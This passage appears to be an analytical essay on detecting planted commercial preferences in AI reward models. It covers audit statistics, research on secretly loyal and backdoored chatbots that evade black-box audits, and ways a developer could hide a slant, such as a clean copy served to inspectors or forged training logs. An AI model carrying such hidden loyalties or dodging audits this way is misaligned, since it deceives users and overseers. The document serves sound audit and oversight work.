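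The same threshold can also miss a real preference. If the company's true win rate is exactly 60%, about half of such audits will measure less than 60% by chance. With 900 pairs, the four-standard-error threshold drops to 56.7%, and the audit detects the preference about 98% of the time.

Testing the average difference in score takes fewer pairs than counting wins. If the differences follow a bell curve, a 60% win rate corresponds to an average bonus of a quarter of their standard deviation. With the same 400 pairs, that average is about five standard errors from zero, while the win rate is about four standard errors from 50%.

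### Ten thousand suspects

An inspector who doesn't know which company might have paid for a preference has to test many names, and each test can produce a false alarm. The table shows the false alarms to expect from 10,000 names if the reward model has no real preference among them, and how often each design would detect a company with a true win rate of 60%. False alarms include names with unusually low or unusually high scores.

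| Pairs per name | Threshold | False alarms | Chance of catching a true 60% | Days of scoring at ten answers a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 standard errors | about 455 | 50% | 2 |
| 400 | 4 standard errors | about 0.6 | 50% | 9 |
| 900 | 4 standard errors | about 0.6 | 98% | 21 |
| 400, then 900 new pairs for each name that passes | 2, then 4 standard errors | about 0.03 | 96% | 10 |

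The small audit in the top row would flag hundreds of false alarms along with one real client. The design in the bottom row does best because its lenient first round misses few real preferences and its fresh second round removes nearly all the false alarms. It takes ten days on one graphics card, a modest amount of computing for a regulator or a newspaper.

If the preference might be triggered by any one of 100 conditions, such as the user's country or trade, the inspector has to test a million combinations of preference and condition. Keeping the expected number of false alarms near 0.6 then takes a threshold of five standard errors, which raises the requirement only from 900 pairs to about 1,200 per combination. But the whole search would take 2.4 billion scores, or more than seven years on the same card. Screening in two rounds would shorten this, but the search would still take a lot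 of compute.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, met the same difficulty with chatbots. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when this would help one particular politician, and to behave normally otherwise. Five ways of questioning the chatbots found nothing until the auditors knew the politician's name, even when they knew which condition set off the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger write that an auditor could in principle try every pairing of name and condition, but that this would take a prohibitive amount of computation, since each pairing needs about 20 automated conversations and a judge to read them. A reward model needs only scores, so the same search takes far less computation per pairing.

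They recommend starting with the names and conditions that a plausible attacker would choose. A carelessly planted preference might also be easier to find. When Lamerton and Roger left out the training examples that taught a chatbot to refuse in similar situations, it showed loyalty to other politicians in 19 of 100 test conversations, compared with none when those examples were included. They suspect that their automated judge overcounted and that the true figure is nearer 13. If reward models behave the same way, a carelessly planted preference for one soft drink might also raise the scores of similar drinks. An inspector could then test product categories before individual names.

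### Why 50% is the wrong baseline

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that a reward model without hidden preferences would treat any two company names alike. But real companies differ in quality and fame, and swapping their names can change whether an answer is true. A sentence praising a storage service for its free plan may be accurate for one company and false for its rival, and a good reward model should score the two versions differently. Base models also learn associations with company names from their pretraining text.

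Suppose that for these reasons the true win rates of 10,000 names vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, even though nobody has planted a preference. An audit with 400 pairs per name would then put about 340 names above 60% or below 40%, compared with 0.6 under the coin-toss assumption. Even with unlimited pairs, about 124 names would lie beyond those limits, because the reward model does favour or disfavour them.

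Lamerton and Roger's audits show that an assumed baseline can mislead. When the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, their smallest trained chatbot displayed the loyal behaviour in 40% of 20 audits, but the untrained chatbot it came from displayed something similar in 70%. A more informative comparison kept the chatbot fixed and changed the politician. In separate tests on the 7-billion-parameter version, the name used in training drew out the behaviour in 18% of attempts, compared with 4% to 8% for four substitute names.

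For a reward model, the baseline can come from other companies' reward models. If nine of them give the company win rates between 57% and 62%, the suspect model's 60% is unremarkable, but if they cluster around 50%, it needs an explanation.

Comparing a suspect reward model with others works best on a short list of names. If each of ten models, including the suspect, is equally likely to be the one that favours a given name most, the suspect will rank first for about 1,000 of 10,000 names by chance. Ranking first is therefore weak evidence unless the gap is large. The comparison can also mislead if several of the ten models descend from the suspect company's own language model, because a preference they all inherited would look normal.

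An inspector can also compare the reward model with the base model it was trained from. The inspector calculates how much more probability the base model assigns to an answer naming the company than to the same answer naming the rival, then checks whether reward training changes the order of the names. Christian and colleagues used this kind of comparison to trace the leanings of reward models to Llama and Gemma. Only the order is comparable, since probabilities and scores have different scales, and a base model also tends to assign more probability to famous names. A preference that appears only after reward training probably came from the preference pairs or something else in that stage. One already present in the base model may be innocent, unless the same company built the base model and put the preference there.

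### From a preference to an intention

An inspector who has made all these comparisons may be sure that a preference exists and still not know how it arose. Talaei and colleagues point out that anyone in a model's supply chain could introduce one, and that ordinary training may produce one by accident. Even a self-serving preference can be unintended. For example, the company's own chatbot may have labelled the preference pairs and passed on the kind of self-preference that Lehr and colleagues found.

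Statistical significance can't settle the matter. Suppose 5% of developers would plant a preference for their own products, all of them would succeed, and 20% of honestly trained reward models would show the same preference by accident. The chance that someone planted the one the inspector has found is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%

More pairs would make the inspector more confident that the preference exists, but they would not change the 20%. To show intent, the inspector needs evidence that honest training would rarely produce.

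Training data can provide evidence that a preference was deliberate. A slight tilt towards a famous company, spread over thousands of labels by many raters, looks like ordinary taste. Taste is a less likely explanation for a batch of pairs from a single source, added late, in which the company's product always beats an almost identical description of a rival's. Counterexamples that limit the preference are also hard to explain as taste. To keep their chatbots' loyalty narrow, Lamerton and Roger included conversations in which the chatbot refused because the politician was a different one or the condition was not met. A similar set of pairs, in which the company wins only for certain customers, would suggest deliberate design. Without such data, a preference's narrowness is weaker evidence, since the preference for triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found also depended on the topic, apparently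 by accident.

Software can help search the data, but a commercial slant would be hard to find this way. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they were. When planted conversations made up an eighth of the data, five of the seven top-rated conversations were planted. When they made up a thirty-second, one of three top-rated conversations was. The planted conversations encouraged political violence, whereas a pair of answers about accounting software would probably not seem concerning.

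Clean-looking training data doesn't rule out a hidden preference either. Talaei and colleagues trained chatbots to prefer Fanta using number sequences that never mentioned soft drinks. The chatbots learned to match the word probabilities of a copy that had been instructed to name Fanta as its favourite soda. A preference label carries much less information than those probabilities because it records only which of two answers won, so the same method may not work on a reward model trained from labels.

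Instructions to raters are the most direct evidence of intent, because they record what somebody asked for. An instruction to prefer answers that recommend the company's products would show that the preference was deliberate. Its absence would not rule out intent, since a developer could give the instruction orally or write the slanted comparison pairs itself. An instruction to check claims about those products carefully could produce a bias that nobody intended.

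When a developer publishes more than one reward model, outsiders can compare the versions. Suppose the company wins 52% of 400 pairs in one version and 64% in the next. The standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. If the base model and the public data stayed the same, something else the developer changed caused the increase, and the inspector can ask about those other changes. If the base model changed too, the new version could have inherited the stronger preference from it.

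### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test will find. A backdoor here is a secret way of altering any input slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants. The assumptions are that nobody can forge digital signatures, or that certain lattice and graph problems have no fast solution.

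The scope of the result depends on the assumption, because each one supports a different construction. The signature-based construction works for any model, but it is hidden only from testers who submit inputs and read outputs, and the trainer has to build a signature check into the model. The constructions based on lattice and graph problems stay hidden even from someone who inspects all the weights and training data, but they apply to simple networks that learn from randomly generated features, where the trainer tampers with the random numbers. Nobody has extended that proof to a reward model fine-tuned from a large language model.

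Such a backdoor would also be awkward to use for steering a chatbot. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the altered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data, or the model would be noticeably less accurate. A chatbot in training would almost never include the secret signal in an answer by accident, so the backdoor would hardly ever affect a score. The developer would have to put the signal into the training prompts.

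*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers the more ordinary route, in which a secret rule reaches the model only through the labels on its training data. If a training procedure can teach a model the rule from labelled examples, an auditor with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule too hard for the auditor to learn this way is therefore also too hard to plant. Kaneko extends the argument to poisoned preference pairs, including cases where a reward model trained on them is then used to train a chatbot.

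Kaneko trained four chatbots of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a fixed reply whenever a list of 16 numbers met a secret condition. When the condition depended on a single position in the list, the chatbots followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and auditing models trained on labelled examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the condition mixed all 16 numbers using a secret key, both the chatbots and the auditing models had about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

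This single-author preprint does not solve the practical problem, because its theorem assumes the auditor is given labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko tested one way of obtaining them, using software that searches a backdoored model for inputs that produce the fixed reply. It worked well enough when the trigger combined up to eight strings of text and mostly failed at ten. The software knew which reply to look for, while an inspector looking for an unknown client's advantage does not. The theorem also assumes that the rule enters through labels alone. A company that trains its own reward model also controls the weights and the random numbers, so Kaneko's result is more reassuring about outsiders who contribute slanted data than about a determined developer.

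### Strong preferences are easier to measure

One practical reply to these limits is that a preference must be strong and common enough to change a product, and such a preference is easier to find. Talaei and colleagues similarly argue that a bias too faint for their method to detect is unlikely to alter a chatbot's behaviour.

The reply is persuasive about the strength of a preference because the chatbot in training has to learn from the same noisy scores that the inspector measures. Suppose that swapping two company names typically moves the score up or down by 2 points for reasons unrelated to the planted preference, and that 600 of the chatbot's 60,000 training prompts ask for a product recommendation. A planted bonus of half a point would be about six standard errors from zero over those 600 prompts, and five over the inspector's 400 pairs. A bonus of 0.05 points would be lost in the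 noise during training, although an inspector who already suspected the company could measure it with 25,600 pairs in about an hour and a half. Real training compares several answers per prompt, so it can pick up somewhat weaker preferences than this estimate suggests.

A similar argument applies to rare triggers. One that occurs in 1 prompt in 10,000 would appear about six times in that training run, which is probably too few to teach the chatbot much. A developer who wanted the chatbot to learn the preference would have to add many more prompts containing the trigger, which would make it common in the training prompts but still rare in everyday use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers test almost entirely on clear roads and then sell to someone who drives only in snow. Testing a reward model only on everyday prompts could similarly miss a preference that matters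 in training, so an inspector should sample from the training prompts whenever the developer publishes them.

A trigger that appears in only 1 in 10,000 prompts can still come up in many conversations. A chatbot that answers a billion prompts a day would encounter it 100,000 times, and if those users are choosing business software, the preference could be worth paying for. An inspector can't tell which company to test from the strength of a preference, but might be able to from the extra training prompts, by counting which products and topics turn up more often than ordinary users would ask about them.

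## What a written description reveals compared with the model itself

Almost every method described so far needs the scores, the preference pairs or the weights. Most developers publish text instead, usually a statement of how they want their chatbot to behave. Text is easy to publish and can record facts that the model doesn't contain, such as the instructions the raters followed. But it is a poor guide to how a reward model scores answers, and developers can leave out anything they want to hide.

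### What each kind of disclosure makes possible

| The developer provides | An outsider can | An outsider still can't |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the reward model's purpose | Compare the chatbot's behaviour with the stated aim | Tell how any answer would score |
| The raters' guidelines or the grader's rubric | See whether the instructions ask for a slant | See how the raters or the grader applied them |
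| The preference pairs | Count which answers won and look for odd batches | Find out what the base model contributed |
| Query access to the scores | Run paired tests and automated searches | Look inside the network, or test in private |
| The weights | Run any test in private, look inside, and edit a preference out | Learn what anybody intended |

Suppose again that a soft-drink maker wants answers about obesity to stress exercise rather than sugar. A description of the model's purpose would probably not mention obesity, and the raters' guidelines might ask for "balanced" answers about diet, which sounds harmless. With the preference pairs, an outsider who thought of the topic could count how often the answer stressing exercise won on questions about weight. With query access, the outsider could write such pairs and measure how many more points the model gives the answer stressing exercise.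 With the weights, the outsider could also remove the preference from a copy of the model, then train one chatbot with the original and one with the copy to compare them.

The table runs roughly from least to most revealing, but publishing the model's weights does not reveal everything listed in the rows above them. Nobody can recover the raters' instructions or the preference pairs from a finished network. A description can also cover parts of training outside the reward model, such as the drift penalty, the weight of each reward signal, or the brevity bonus that NVIDIA added by a separate formula for Nemotron 3 Nano.

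When an inspector has only query access, the developer's computers return the scores, so the developer can see which company names the inspector is testing. A dishonest developer could answer those queries from a copy of the model with the hidden preferences removed. An inspector who downloads the weights avoids this problem by running the model independently.

### What developers publish now

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution publicly describe how each company wants its chatbots to behave. System cards for new chatbots mostly report tests of the finished product. Outsiders can compare a chatbot's answers with these documents, but the documents describe the trained model, and neither company has released the reward signals behind its current chatbots. OpenAI's account of the goblins is unusual because it discusses a single reward signal, and the company published it only after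 the signal had gone wrong.

The Skywork team's paper is much more detailed. Liu and colleagues name their starting dataset, describe where the rest came from and explain how they labelled it. A language model first wrote notes on each pair of answers, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer should contain, along with a guideline for judging that pair. Human annotators checked and edited the notes, then made the final decision. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine, and they could consult a chatbot but not rely on it entirely. For pairs that no person labelled, several language models judged the two answers repeatedly, in random order, and the team merged the results to reduce the bias of any one model.

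A written description can contain information that the weights could never provide, and some of it is useful to an inspector. For example, a language model drafted the guideline for each human decision, so its preferences could have influenced labels that Liu and colleagues still call "human annotation". An inspector who knows this can test whether the reward model shares the drafting model's preferences.

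Liu and colleagues also chose which pairs to label next based on the reward model's mistakes. For each human-labelled pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. Where the model was right, they retrieved fewer, depending on its confidence. This procedure corrects errors the human labels reveal, but it would not correct a preference the annotators shared, because the reward model would be counted as right when it agreed with them.

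### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this information in writing. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents. Developers can show compliance by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which turns the list into a form.

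One field of the form covers the training process, including "what the model is designed to optimise for", in a recommended 400 words. The sample entry describes a model trained on human preferences "to align the model with human values and make it more useful". That would be true of almost any commercial chatbot, including one whose reward model secretly favoured a soft drink. The entry also leaves out whether the developer used a reward model or trained the chatbot directly on the preference pairs.

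Other fields in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* cover the reasons for key design choices (200 words), how the developer obtained, selected and annotated its data (300 words) and any methods for dealing with biases in the data (200 words). These fields and the training field come to about 1,100 words, all for the authorities only. The AI Office may request only what is strictly necessary for its work and must respect trade secrets. A company that builds a product on the chatbot doesn't receive these fields, but it can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's limitations. Under the Commission's Code, the developer should normally answer within 14 days.

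According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must publish a summary of their training content. The Code only encourages them to consider publishing the rest of the documentation.

Developers who release a model under a free licence may not have to document it for the authorities. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and must not charge for it. These conditions apply to the chatbot, so a developer could meet them without releasing or describing the reward model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

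None of these provisions requires a developer to release a reward model, though a reward model might conceivably fall under the Act in its own right. Under the Commission's FAQ, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, among other things. A reward model that outputs only a score does not meet the language condition, but NVIDIA's GenRMs write text. The FAQ also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product. A broad reading could cover a large generative reward model used only internally, but the Commission's guidelines are not binding and the FAQ does not discuss this case.

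The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Mondaq reports that some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary. The AI Office does not seem to have asked in either group of requests which answers the developers' reward signals favour.

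### Comparing descriptions with measurements

The Skywork models allow a direct comparison, because Liu and colleagues described them in detail and other researchers then tested them. Liu and colleagues claim "resistance to stylistic biases" for the series, based on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of answers. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model scored 82.6 on it, and GPT-4o scored 73.1. The other researchers found that the models penalise padded answers enough to rank some wrong solutions above correct ones, although a reader of the description would expect length to make little difference to the scores.

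Neither the claim nor the benchmark score was false, since a model can do well on RM-Bench and still mishandle padding. A well-informed reader might have known to test length in both directions, because Fein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attempts to remove length bias often overcorrect. But a reader could not have told from the text whether the penalty would appear or how large it would be.

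The sycophancy results are harder to predict from a written description. From the shared recipe, a reader might correctly guess that the smallest of the three Skywork models would side most often with a user's wrong suggestion. The reader would probably also guess that the Llama-based model, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking, would be the least sycophantic, but the Qwen-based model of the same size was less sycophantic.

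A written description of a reward model has to name the base model, because in training runs by Christian and colleagues the base model affected the values the reward model ended up with. The name helps only if somebody has already measured related models. For example, measurements showing that Llama-based reward models lean towards "freedom" support a reasonable prediction about the next one.

In the goblin case, even the people who wrote the description did not predict the result. In its instructions for the Nerdy personality, OpenAI told the model that the world's "strangeness must be acknowledged, analyzed, and enjoyed". A reader might expect some odd metaphors from that line, but OpenAI wrote that it "unknowingly" gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Even with full access, its staff found the cause only by comparing scores.

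All these preferences were accidental, and a written description is even less likely to reveal deliberate favouritism. A developer that had slanted the scores towards its own products could accurately describe the base model, the number of preference pairs and the goal of helpfulness without mentioning the slant, or it could lie. Testing the model itself doesn't depend on the developer's honesty in the same way, provided the inspector has the right model and knows what to test.

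### What only a description can supply

A written description states what the developer intended, which no measurement can establish, and inspectors can compare the model's scores with that intent. A preference for the developer's own products would contradict a statement that the reward model treats them like any others, but the developer could defend the preference if the description gave only a vague aim such as helpfulness.

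A specific promise also makes a measured preference stronger evidence of intent. In the earlier calculation, with accidental preferences in 20% of honestly trained reward models, a preference that an inspector found was deliberate about 21% of the time. Suppose instead that every developer has promised equal treatment, and that honest developers test their reward models before making the promise, which cuts accidental preferences to 2%. If the share of dishonest developers stays at 5%, the chance that the preference is deliberate becomes

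0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 72%

The promise might deter some dishonest developers, which would lower this figure, but that would be a benefit in itself.

A false description can also lead to a fine. *Article 101*, on the European Commission's site, lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The weights alone could not lead to a comparable fine because they contain no statements about the model that could be false.

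The threat works only if somebody can show that the statement is false, and "to align the model with human values" is too vague for that. A more useful description would include a claim that outsiders can test. For example, a developer could state that replacing its name with a competitor's changes the average score by less than 0.2 points over 1,000 requests for product advice. If the difference typically varies by 2 points between requests, an inspector with query access could measure the average to within about 0.12 points. The developer would have to run the test before publishing the claim, which might reveal an accidental preference.

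### When the rubric does the scoring

Guidelines for human raters affect a dedicated reward model only indirectly and are not part of its input. A language-model grader, however, is given its rubric every time it scores an answer. Publishing the rubric therefore releases part of the scoring system, and anyone with the same grader can use it to score new answers, or edit a criterion and see which scores change.

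Reading the rubric doesn't reveal the grader's own leanings. Suppose a rubric for advice on online storage gives 4 points for accurate prices, 3 for matching the user's needs and 3 for clarity, and mentions no brand. If the grader gives the clarity points to 70% of answers that recommend its developer's service and to 60% of equally clear answers that recommend a rival's, answers recommending the developer's service score 0.3 points higher for clarity on average.

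To reproduce the scores, an outsider also needs the exact version of the grader and its full prompt. The prompt can include a line assigning the grader an identity, which would normally sit outside the rubric. Lehr and colleagues found that such a line can change which company the grader favours. If the grader is a commercial model that its owner later withdraws, nobody can repeat the test. When the network in training grades its own answers, as at DeepSeek, the grader changes during training, so an outsider with the rubric and the finished chatbot would still lack the grader that scored the early answers.

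### Objections to releasing reward models

One objection to publishing a reward model is that it becomes easier to exploit. Anyone with the weights can search for garbled texts that score very highly, as Christian and colleagues did. Later chatbots could also learn to exploit a reward model's flaws from published accounts in their training data. Anthropic's auditing game makes this plausible, because its chatbot exploited even the five supposed biases that appeared only in its training documents.

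A chatbot in training can learn to exploit a reward model's scores even if the model is never published, and publication may let outsiders find flaws that the developer missed. A developer could also publish a reward model only after retiring it. This would protect the current model, but inspectors would always be examining an old one.

Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle. A competitor could use a released reward model to train its own chatbot without paying for any preference data. Even with only query access, it could collect scores and train a copy to imitate them. Skywork built its first reward models from about 80,000 preference pairs, which would take only 160,000 scores to label. The two-round search for a favoured company among 10,000 names would use nearly 9 million. A cap low enough to prevent copying would also prevent this search, but it would easily allow a test of one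 suspected company, which takes 800 scores.

The privacy objection applies mainly to the preference data. Real users' conversations can contain names and medical details, and raters' choices on political questions can reveal their opinions. Even with the names removed, someone could sometimes recognise a person by what they wrote. One alternative is to let an auditor run searches on the data where it is stored and publish only the results. For example, an auditor using the method of Movva and colleagues could publish the list of features without the conversations.

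The objection that no single reward model explains a commercial chatbot is largely correct. Developers combine several signals and change them often, so releasing one could give false reassurance, as the GPT-4o update illustrates. This is a reason to publish more about the mixture, including a dated list of the signals and their weights. Developers could publish such a list with little effort, even if they kept the signals private. The Commission's Code already commits its signatories to update their documentation when a model changes and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. Authorities could therefore ask for a history of the stated training goals, though if it were only as detailed as the sample entry, it might contain little about reward signals.

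### Supervised access for auditors

Many of these objections are weaker if only a few auditors get access and can't share what they learn. *Article 92* of the AI Act (European Commission online edition) provides for something like this. It lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies when the documents the Office has requested are insufficient. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

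The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies the access the Commission can demand. It may cover the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and it may include every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Several of the conditions would suit an audit of a reward model:

- The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging of its queries, so the provider could not see which company names an expert was testing.
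- It can set a minimum speed, which matters for a search that takes ten days at ten answers a second.
- It must consider an expert's ties to the provider, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months.
- Experts must keep what they see confidential.

It is uncertain whether the Commission could use these powers on a reward model. The regulation covers "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned" that the evaluation needs, but its article on access does not mention reward models. A provider could argue that a reward model is a separate tool used in training. The Commission could reply that it can't check a statement about what the model is designed to optimise for without seeing what the provider optimised. An evaluation also needs one of two permitted grounds, and a false statement in the documentation seems to fit them more easily than a slant towards the provider's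 own products does.

With this kind of access, the public would have to trust the Commission's account, and academics could not repeat the tests. A developer could reduce that problem by letting independent researchers submit their own prompts through the auditor and publish the average results.

### Proving that the inspected model was the one used

Inspectors who find nothing wrong with a released reward model still need evidence that it was the one used to train the chatbot. The developer could have trained the chatbot with a slanted reward model and released a clean one, or released the right network but left out a bonus added by a separate formula.

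A developer could publish a hash of the reward model, a short fingerprint computed from its file, before training. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the developer could later prove that the released file existed before training began, but not that they used it in training. The Commission's form has a field for such evidence, but the field covers the model on sale, not the reward model.

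Outsiders could look for traces of the reward model in the chatbot. The formula that Christian and colleagues used to turn the difference between two language models into a reward score can serve this purpose. Let p be the chatbot before the reward training, q the chatbot afterwards and β the weight of the drift penalty. Under ideal training, any two answers A and B to the same prompt should satisfy

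[log q(A) − log p(A)] − [log q(B) − log p(B)] = (r(A) − r(B)) / β

If the released reward model scores A 0.3 points above B and β is 0.1, the score difference divided by β is 3, so training should have made A about 20 times (e^3) more likely relative to B. An outsider could compare this prediction with the actual change for thousands of pairs. Christian and colleagues did not use their formula to identify a reward model.

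The method needs the chatbot from just before the reward training, which developers don't always publish. Even the correct reward model would fit imperfectly, because real training stops short of the ideal and mixes in other signals. A good fit also would not rule out a small slant. Suppose score gaps typically vary by 2 points, and the reward model the developer used adds or subtracts half a point in 1% of pairs, depending on which answer names the developer's product. Its score gaps would still have a correlation of about 0.9997 with those of the clean model. Only a separate check on product questions would reveal the difference.

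An auditor inside the company could do better by picking answers at random from the training logs, scoring them again with the released model and comparing the results with the rewards used in training. If a different reward model had scored 1% of the answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The comparison has to use the total reward for each answer, including every bonus and penalty, or it would miss a slant added by a separate formula.

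A determined developer could forge the logs by rescoring every answer with the clean reward model after training. To detect this, the auditor could start from a copy of the chatbot saved partway through training, repeat the next 100 steps using the logged answers and rewards, and compare the result with the next saved copy. Forged rewards would push the weights in a different direction. Repeating 100 steps out of 10,000 would take about 1% of the original computation. Even with genuine logs, the repeat would not match exactly because computers round differently, so the auditor would have to allow some tolerance, which might hide a very small slant. The developer would also have to save the copies, logs and training code before anyone asked for them.
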